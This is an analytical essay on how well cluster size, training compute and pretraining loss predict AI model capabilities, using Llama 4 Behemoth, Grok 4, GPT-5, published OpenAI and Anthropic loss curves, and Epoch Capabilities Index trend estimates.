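The size of an announced cluster can be a misleading guide to how many GPUs a model was trained on, as Meta's case shows. In October 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, bigger than anything he had seen reported elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta is using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI GPUs*. Six months later, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported that the company had pretrained Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, on 32,000 GPUs.

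Meta also gave enough detail for outsiders to estimate the compute. Behemoth is a mixture of experts with 288 billion active parameters, and the training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. With C = 6ND that is

6 × 2.88e11 × 3e13 = 5.2e25 FLOP

or about 2.4 times GPT-4's compute and 1.4 times that of Llama 3.1 405B. At Meta's reported speed of 390 trillion operations per second for each GPU, the run would take 48 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could have done more than ten times as much in 100 days at 8 bits and 35% utilisation.

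That reported speed is about 20% of an H100's 8-bit peak. Llama 3 had reached roughly 400 trillion operations per second per chip, or 41% of the 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak. Meta therefore gained no speed per chip by moving to 8-bit numbers, probably because mixtures of experts need more communication between chips. A forecaster who relied on the announced cluster size and the usual assumptions about 8-bit training would have overestimated both the number of chips and the output of each one.

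The compute estimate is a lower bound because Meta gave the token count as "more than" 30 trillion. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) believed in *Meta Superintelligence* that Behemoth needed substantially more tokens, apparently three to four times the 15 trillion used for Llama 3. That would raise the estimate to between 8e25 and 1e26 FLOP, still well short of what the announced cluster could supply.

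In April 2025, while Behemoth was still in training, Meta claimed that the model beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. By May, Meta had delayed the release to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Analytics India Magazine, citing the New York Times, later reported that Meta had finished training the model, held it back because of poor internal results, and then stopped testing it. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) describes the Llama 4 release as the disaster that led Zuckerberg to rebuild Meta's AI organisation.

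Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou blame four things for Behemoth's failure, and none of them is a shortage of chips:

- In standard attention, the mechanism by which a model looks back at earlier text, the cost grows with the square of the text's length. Meta saved computation by cutting the text into blocks. A token at the start of a block could then see earlier blocks only through a few special layers, which made long chains of reasoning difficult.
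- A mixture of experts needs a rule for sending tokens to experts. In most models each token gets a fixed number of experts. Meta began with the reverse rule, under which each expert takes a fixed number of tokens. This keeps all the chips busy in training but works badly when a finished model writes one token at a time. Meta switched partway through, and the result was worse than if it had used the standard rule throughout.
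- Meta also changed its source of text during the run, from public collections to pages that it had gathered itself, and had trouble cleaning them and removing duplicates.
- The team adopted some design choices without testing them properly in small models, and nobody with enough authority decided between competing research directions.

These conclusions come from an outside firm, and it is hard to prove afterwards why a run failed. If they are right, no scaling law could have predicted Behemoth's performance well, because Meta changed the training recipe partway through the largest run.

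Part of the benefit of a very large training run can appear in the scores of a smaller model. Meta trained two smaller models, Maverick and Scout, partly to imitate Behemoth's predictions, a technique called distillation. Interconnects speculates that OpenAI similarly used GPT-4.5 to train the version of GPT-4o that beat it in Karpathy's polls.

### Grok 4

At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that xAI had increased training 100-fold since Grok 2, with a tenfold increase for Grok 3 and another for Grok 4, R&D World reported. But the second tenfold increase was in reinforcement learning alone, so total training compute probably no more than doubled from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI's estimates for those two models imply almost no increase.

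Grok 4 also learned to use certain tools during training, which Grok 3 had not, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. A second version, Grok 4 Heavy, ran several copies of the model on the same problem. Heavy solved more than half of the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems on which earlier models had scored in single digits. Tools and parallel attempts account for some of that jump, and they add to the cost of every answer. xAI charged $300 a month for Heavy and $30 for the ordinary version.

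Grok 4 avoided GPT-4.5's main weakness as a product, its high price. Developers could use it for $15 per million output tokens, a tenth of what GPT-4.5 cost. Yet the largest known training run did not put xAI clearly ahead. Transformer reports that observers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, both apparently smaller. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI tried brute force because good algorithms are hard to find and spending money is easier.

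### GPT-5

Under the version-number rule, GPT-5 should have used 100 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2e27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5.

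According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, which covers all later training. Then they learned to train models to reason, and found that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training would have produced an equally good model.

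Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself mainly because it would have taken too long. Reasoning training needs many experiments and carefully made problems, and each experiment takes longer on a larger model. OpenAI could finish a smaller model sooner, which mattered because Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, although Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that a pretraining run on the scale people had expected would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which he thought would have been irresponsible when the company needed them for customers and research.

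The account is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it, and the estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. The results fit the account well. Epoch AI finds that the 50% time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (5.2 doublings) and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (4.6 doublings). Training compute rose about 70-fold between the first pair and less than tenfold between the second, if GPT-4.5 really was a tenfold increase over GPT-4. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly as large despite a far smaller increase in training compute, so most of it must have come from other sources.

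GPT-5 was not unusual in this. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once post-training was no longer a cheap substitute for more pre-training. OpenAI does not disclose its training compute, so outsiders will find that prediction hard to check.

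### Grok 5 and the models of 2026

Grok 5 should eventually provide another case of a model whose training site is known to outsiders, at a site far bigger than the original Colossus. In May 2026 it was still in training at Colossus 2, according to SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, as quoted by Willison (2026). The same passage discloses that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, through May 2029, for computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2. SpaceX was therefore renting out part of these clusters to a direct competitor while still training its own next model. A forecaster can no longer tell from a site's size or owner whose model will benefit.

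Anthropic's Mythos models are harder to use as evidence because outside estimates of their training compute range from less than Grok 4's to more than twice as much. Depending on the estimate used, they could support either the view that scale has begun to produce gains again or the view that better methods are responsible. Finding that a model is close to the existing capability trend would not settle the question either, because that trend already reflects both growing compute and improving methods, and any mixture of the two could put a model on it.

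### The cases side by side

| Model | Hardware | Training compute against its predecessor | Results | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | About 100,000 H100s | 10 to 15 times Grok 2 | Ahead of smaller models in mathematics, science and programming, level in general knowledge | Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming |
| GPT-4.5 | Several linked clusters, size undisclosed | About 10 times GPT-4 under the naming rule, 3 to 28 times in outside estimates | Better than GPT-4o throughout, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet at coding | Two years of improved methods |
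| Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 GPUs | 1.4 to 2.7 times Llama 3.1 405B | Meta claimed leads on some tests, then held the model back | Attention, routing and data |
| Grok 4 | Colossus, by then 200,000 GPUs | 1 to 2 times Grok 3 | High scores, but no clear lead over GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 | Far more reinforcement learning, tools, parallel copies |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Better than GPT-4.5 at coding and search | Reasoning training on a smaller model |

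Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are the only tests of the tenfold step, and both improved on earlier models. Without reasoning, they scored 75% and 71% on GPQA, while the other non-reasoning models in xAI's comparison scored between 54% and 66%. Better data and methods must account for some of the improvement, but compute very likely contributed too, because two developers working separately saw the kind of gains expected from scaling experiments.

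The two models also had different strengths. GPT-4.5 scored 19 points higher than Grok 3 on SimpleQA, and Grok 3 scored about 15 points higher on AIME. If they used similar amounts of compute, as several estimates suggest, a forecaster could not have predicted from compute alone which would be better at mathematics and which would know more facts.

Training compute was a poor guide to how developers ranked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4.5 at coding, GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run, and Grok 4 did not gain a clear lead over rivals that had apparently used less compute. Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning training helps explain why. If one new technique is worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, a developer using it on an old cluster can match a developer with a new cluster that lacks it. The developer with the larger cluster should win when both use the same methods,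 but developers' methods differed in 2025.

Five cases are too few to measure how much of each gain came from compute, and the developers chose which results to publish. Outsiders know about Behemoth's failure largely because Meta announced the model before finishing its training. A similar failure at a company that said nothing until its model worked would not appear in the table.

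## Loss figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic

A finished model's scores reflect both its pretraining and everything the developer does afterwards. In late 2026, two developers released figures for pretraining alone. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law experiments, replied with the losses of Claude models since 2023. Leading developers normally treat such figures as trade secrets, as the Hindustan Times notes.

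Pachocki and Kaplan debated whether developers should use loss to decide when to slow down. Part of the debate was about how well loss predicts ability, and predicting ability from loss is also the last step in a forecast from cluster size.

### What each loss measures

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its internal code, which it keeps out of training. Pachocki chose this text because OpenAI's researchers rely on it most to judge pretraining progress. He gives no values for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data make code a poor test of their general ability.

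Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of its curve and OpenAI's can be compared, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Claude 1's loss was 0.313 and GPT-3.5's about 0.99, but a change of units can produce a gap that large, so the figures don't show that Claude 1 was the better predictor. OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms per token. If a token of code averaged four bytes (an invented figure), GPT-4o's 0.904 per token would equal 0.33 bits per byte. Comparing percentage changes removes the effect of a constant difference in units, but some text is still easier to predict than other text.

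Developers can make their losses comparable by using the same test. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base, measured on OpenAI's evaluation set with OpenAI's permission. The two companies also use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Suleyman put MAI-2 Base in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol and suggested that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte.

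### The abilities Pachocki ties to each level

The table lists OpenAI's losses beside the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The value for GPT-4.5 comes from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Kaplan's post. The third column is e^(−loss), the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Ability |
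|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | None named |
| Models of 2026 | below 0.8 | above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

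OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that the important results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, said that nobody on Earth had predicted it. The table was therefore compiled afterwards and can't count as a series of successful forecasts.

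It also doesn't show that the lower loss caused the mathematical results. As thezvi points out, everything about these models was improving over time, so loss would correlate with ability even if much of the improvement had other causes.

Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 extrapolates from this record. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. The forecast is hard to score because almost any impressive new ability would fit it. A forecast that named the ability and the loss at which it should appear would be much easier to prove wrong.

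OpenAI may be close to the range of 0.70 to 0.68. It had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If loss kept falling at 0.156 a year, the rate METR's researchers estimate for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the rate of the previous three years, it would take one and a half to two and a half years.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

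Kaplan presented the losses alongside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic built the AECI from Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. They are still close for older models. The ECI scores are 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, and the AECI scores are 142.5 and 149.

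| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the AECI. Ranking GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 by loss alone would put GPT-4.5 first, but it was third by AECI score. o1 and o3 scored higher because they had RL and the long reasoning that comes with it, which GPT-4.5 lacked.

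GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answered without a separate reasoning stage, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Loss seems to be a reasonable guide when post-training is similar, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI didn't post-train the two models identically.

The three Sonnets are a clearer example of progress without better pretraining. They came out over eight months and had nearly the same loss, so they may well have shared a base model. Their AECI scores rose by 10.5 points, or about 16 a year. Over a longer period, from September 2024, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The Sonnets therefore improved at roughly the pace of the whole frontier while their loss barely changed.

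Pachocki's view that later training draws out latent abilities is a possible answer. On this view, o1 and o3 may have shown what a base model with a loss of about 0.90 could do all along. This defence is coherent, but it treats loss as a measure of potential, and nobody knows how much potential a base model has before it is trained further. GPT-4.5 may have had more potential than o3. For an outsider trying to predict the product, a loss of about 0.90 is compatible with an AECI anywhere from 127 to 149, a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress at the ECI's recent pace.

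### From a flat curve to a steep one

thezvi reads the chart as showing little difference in loss between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with GPT-4.5 as an exception. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from post-training and reasoning. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached a loss of 0.761.

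*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI published only 13 values, so each line is fitted to few points. METR's range for the acceleration is roughly four- to tenfold, according to 机器之心.

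Pachocki attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he says AI systems made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. He doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute. That split is the important one for a forecast based on cluster size, because a developer can improve its methods without a new cluster.

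Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster, though the change was smaller than OpenAI's. It fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 7% a year. Over the next seven months it fell to 0.225, equivalent to about 18% a year. OpenAI's recent fall of 0.156 a year is a similar percentage of its 2026 loss, and its acceleration was larger because its loss fell much more slowly at first. But Anthropic's 0.225 belongs to an unreleased model. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in September, had a loss of 0.237, and the fall from April to that release is equivalent to about 12% a year.

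These are the Claude models of 2026 for which 机器之心 gives both figures:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

With one exception, a lower loss goes with a higher score, which is a big change from the Sonnets of 2024 and 2025. However, the gain in score for a given fall in loss varies widely. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points, while from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, loss fell three times as much and the score rose by only 2 points. The effect of loss also can't be separated from that of everything else Anthropic improved, because the comparison covers only seven models, all made by one company within half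 a year.

The AECI of OpenAI's models rose by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3 (about 24 a year), when loss was flat, and by about 27 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra (about 17 a year), when loss fell by 0.141. If loss drove ability at a fixed rate, ability should instead have started to rise much faster in 2026. METR found the same mismatch with the ECI, whose rise did not speed up nearly as much as the fall in loss.

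One possible explanation is that the first reasoning models brought a one-off gain, and better pretraining took over as that gain ran out. Another is that the benchmarks miss some of what the newest models can do, such as solving open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's internal models fit Pachocki's view better, since they gained 10.5 points from August to November, but three data points are too few to settle it. A forecaster who predicted seven times faster progress on benchmarks because loss was falling seven times faster would have been badly wrong.

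### Whether the acceleration is real

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits having only a small amount of held-out data. A small sample makes each loss value less certain, but it matters less for comparisons between models, because every model is tested on the same text and an unusually hard file raises all the losses.

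Leakage would be more serious. If a tenth of the snapshot, or very similar code, were in the training data of later models, and they learned to predict it almost perfectly, a loss of 0.88 would fall to about 0.79 with no improvement on anything else. OpenAI excludes the snapshot from training, and there is no evidence of leakage.

The published values also may not correct for a change of tokenizer. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k for GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens (another invented figure), each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.86 on the old scale, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91 that the chart wouldn't show. The tokenizer change may therefore partly explain the flat stretch, but a change made in 2024 can't explain a steep fall that began in 2026.

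The acceleration in pretraining is probably not just an artefact, although the factor of seven is less certain. Microsoft's model reached 0.819 on the same code, and Microsoft had less opportunity than OpenAI to train on anything like it by accident. Anthropic's curve also steepened that year on different data, though less sharply for its released models than for its internal ones.

### Loss as a limit on development

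Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has some advantages as a basis for such limits. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, it saturates more slowly than benchmarks, and developers can measure it before RL begins. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

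Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit, starting from a comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5. A limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two, as IT之家 also reports.

A limit could also weaken the connection between loss and ability. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several choices that would make the measured loss look worse without making the model worse after RL:

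- The developer could lower the learning rate differently near the end of pretraining.
- It could train on an additional objective alongside next-token prediction, or replace it with a different one, such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds.
- It could leave the format of the test text slightly different from that of the training text.

Developers might make these choices without meaning to cheat. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer near the limit would have little reason to avoid them. A developer has more to lose by making a model look worse on the ECI, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Developers might also shift their effort to RL on smaller base models, and even move some ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where a limit on pretraining would not count it.

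These arguments are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal as he worded it, because he also asked for other measurements. Kaplan would likewise keep loss as an early warning and combine it with the ECI, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. They differ mainly over how much weight to give loss.

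### The floor and the missing compute axis

OpenAI doesn't know the floor of its loss on this code. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach that floor, while each small improvement in loss brings a larger gain in intelligence. Not knowing the floor makes it hard to estimate compute from loss.

As a rough check, GPT-4.5's loss implies a floor of about 0.81, well above the 0.761 that GPT-6.2 Astra later reached. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.034 below GPT-4's and, under OpenAI's naming rule, about ten times the compute. With the refitted Chinchilla constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible loss. If that 34% was 0.034, GPT-4's reducible loss was only 0.10. A forecaster who did this calculation in early 2025 would have concluded that pretraining was close to exhausted, at least for predicting code.

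At least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The constants come from general text and may not apply to code. If GPT-4.5 had only three times GPT-4's compute, as the lowest outside estimate implies, the floor comes out at 0.72, which is consistent with every published value. The change of tokenizer could have hidden part of GPT-4.5's improvement. OpenAI may also have trained its later models on more or better code, which would lower the loss on this test more than on ordinary text.

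The same problem affects any attempt to express the progress since GPT-4 as effective compute. Under those constants, the fall from 0.91 to 0.761 corresponds to about five times the compute with an invented floor of 0.30, and about 120 times with a floor of 0.65.

Both companies plotted loss against date rather than compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would love to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead. He takes the falling loss as evidence that pretraining still works, and finds it fascinating how well loss continues to match the models' perceived performance in real use. Both could be true even if larger runs did not cause the drop, and OpenAI's chart would look the same either way. The steep part of the curve could be ordinary scaling if OpenAI used ten times as much compute for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-5.2, but if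 it used the same amount, the improvement came entirely from better methods and data.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that recent algorithmic progress has been so fast that it accounts for most of the growth in ability, and that a model's total training compute is now a far worse indicator of its ability than its pretraining loss. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without a training run above 1e26 FLOP, a level that most Claude models of 2026 stayed under. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it.

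If Kaplan is right, a tenfold larger cluster helps a developer mainly by letting it try more ideas, and the size of the final run reveals little. Kaplan can see the compute figures behind this judgement, but Anthropic has not published them for each model, so outsiders can't check how much of the fall in Claude's loss came from larger runs.

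## Compute and capability across many released models

OpenAI and Anthropic plotted their losses by date and left out the compute. Outside researchers can partly make up for this by collecting scores for as many released models as they can find, plotting them against release date or estimated training compute, and fitting a line. This takes few resources and covers commercial models, which almost no published controlled experiment does. But the models also differ in ways other than compute, and the line mixes the effects of all these differences.

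Six models whose compute outsiders can estimate without using benchmark scores illustrate the problem. Their scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 126.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4e24 | 133.1 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 139.1 |
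| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 146.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2e24 | 146.1 |

Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. In this table, release date predicts score much better than compute does. But the six models are not a random sample, and the compute column leaves out an advantage that companies behind the frontier have. Denain and Wu point out that they can learn from publications and rumours, or train on text generated by a leading model.

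Within one family of models the picture is much tidier, as Ruan and colleagues found when they compared general ability with compute.

### The index and its trend

The ECI can compare models that are too far apart for any single test. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and o3 would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, so neither benchmark alone could measure the gap between them. The ECI links the two through models of intermediate capability. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with fewer than four scores. On the original scale, WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. One unit on that scale equals roughly 24 ECI points.

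A single overall score doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better at fixing software than its overall score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test with images. The researchers also checked whether developers had inflated their models' scores on the index by training for popular tests. Models scored about 3 ECI points higher on benchmarks that developers report than on those they don't, but the difference could be due to chance.

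Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year afterwards (13 to 18). The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The second rate is close to the 14 points a year in Epoch AI's later fit.

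Seventeen points are few for detecting a change in trend. In the Rosetta Stone work's own tests, its method for detecting accelerations raised a false alarm 38% of the time on artificial data that had none. Still, two lines did better than one in about 80% to 90% of Epoch AI's resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. The speed-up is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

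The largest known training run has hardly grown since early 2025, but the best ECI score rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 a year later. This is some evidence against the view that the size of the largest run determines how fast capability improves.

However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the largest training run to date and the best model usually belonged to different companies. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 6.6e25 FLOP, with a range from 2e25 to 2e26. The top-scoring model's training compute could therefore have risen severalfold after GPT-5 without passing Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP.

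### Why the trend does not reveal the value of a tenfold step

Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year while training compute grows fivefold a year, its long-run rate. A fivefold increase is 0.70 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. If compute caused the whole rise, a tenfold step would raise the index by 15/0.70, or about 21 points.

But methods improved over the same years. If algorithmic progress triples what each FLOP achieves every year, effective compute grows 15-fold, which is 1.18 tenfold steps, and each step is worth 13 points. With sixfold algorithmic progress, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and a step is worth 10. In general,

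points per year = k × log₁₀(g × a)

where k is the value of a tenfold step, g the yearly growth in training compute and a the yearly gain from better methods. The trend supplies the number on the left, and outsiders have a rough idea of g. Any number of pairs of k and a will then fit equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

Adding more frontier models to the chart doesn't separate the effect of compute from the effect of method, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Separating them requires models that differ in compute but hardly at all in method. The Rosetta Stone work used three model families from Meta, each with four sizes. On average, a tenfold increase in compute within a family raised capability by 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points.

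The two models trained at around the 100,000-GPU scale allow a rough check of the 9-point estimate. Grok 3 scored 8.3 points more than Grok 2, with 10 to 15 times the compute. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4, with perhaps ten times the compute and two years of better methods. Each score has a margin of error of several points, and xAI also changed its training between models, so the close match is partly luck. A value of around 7 to 12 points still seems reasonable. At 15 points a year, that is six to ten months of ordinary progress at the frontier.

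The step may be worth less for models that are already large. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so compute rose in proportion to the number of parameters:

| Step | Increase in compute | Gain in ECI | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 70 billion parameters | 8.8 times | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 70 to 405 billion parameters | 5.8 times | 3.5 | 4.6 |

Some of this bend may come from increasing the model's size without adding training text, and the smallest model's score is uncertain by many points. But the 405-billion-parameter model used about twice as much compute as GPT-4, so it is the closest of the three to the models a 100,000-GPU cluster would train.

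### Estimates of algorithmic progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates *a*, the yearly gain from better methods, in several ways. The last column of this table shows what the formula above gives for each central estimate, using 15 points and fivefold compute growth a year.

| Method | Central estimate per year | Range | Implied value of a tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of compute from the Llama families, trend among the most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 10 points |
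| Value of compute from the Llama families, trend among the models with the most efficient methods | 9 times | 3 to 40 | 9 points |
| Value of compute from all models with compute estimates, trend among the most capable | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 | 13 points |
| One regression on date and compute together | 20 times | 7 to 40 | 7.5 points |
| Search for cheaper models that match an earlier one's capability | 10 times | 2 to 400 | 9 points |

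The estimates vary mainly because the measured gain in capability from compute varies. To get the yearly efficiency gain, the researchers divide the yearly rise in capability at fixed compute by the gain per unit of log compute, then take the exponential, so a small error in the divisor becomes a large error in the result. Data from the Llama 2 family give a fourfold yearly efficiency gain. Data from Llama 3.1, in which the same increase in compute appears to add a little over half as much capability, give a twentyfold gain. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

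Each alternative method has its own weakness. Fitting one line through all models underestimates algorithmic progress, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and the line attributes the gains from both to compute. In the regression on date and compute, the two variables rose together, so a few unusual models can push the estimate up or down. Searching for later models that match earlier ones with less compute depends on which pairs of models happen to be released. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used perhaps a fifth of the compute. Treated as a monthly rate, that difference would imply that methods improve about 240-million-fold a year.

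Studies also disagree about which compute to count. Developers can use distillation or synthetic text from a model trained with a lot of compute to train another with much less, and the second model's FLOP total leaves out the first's. Counting the second model as if it were trained without this help makes training methods look more efficient than they are. The researchers excluded the cases they knew about, but developers often don't disclose that they trained a model this way.

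The disagreement matters less for predicting the effect of a larger cluster than for predicting next year's progress without new chips. Because the formula takes a logarithm, a tenfold step is worth between 6 and 21 points across the full range from 1 to 50. Under the main method's range, improved methods alone could add about 2 to 12 points a year at a fixed amount of compute.

All of these estimates assume that a better method helps equally at every size, which may not be true. As an invented example, suppose that old methods gain 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, new methods gain 10, and the two score equally at 1e22 FLOP. At 1e24 FLOP the new methods lead by 4 points, and the old ones would need about three times the compute to match them. At 1e26 FLOP the lead is 8 points, and the old methods would need ten times the compute.

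In that case, dividing the gain between methods and compute makes little sense, because the developer needed both. A developer with the new methods and a small cluster would see little improvement, and a pause in the growth of training runs would also slow apparent algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises this possibility but lacks the data to test it.

### Compute for experiments

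Developers also use chips to find better methods, so chips and methods are not simply rival explanations. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and much of the rest paid for experiments, including tests of whether an idea still works in larger models.

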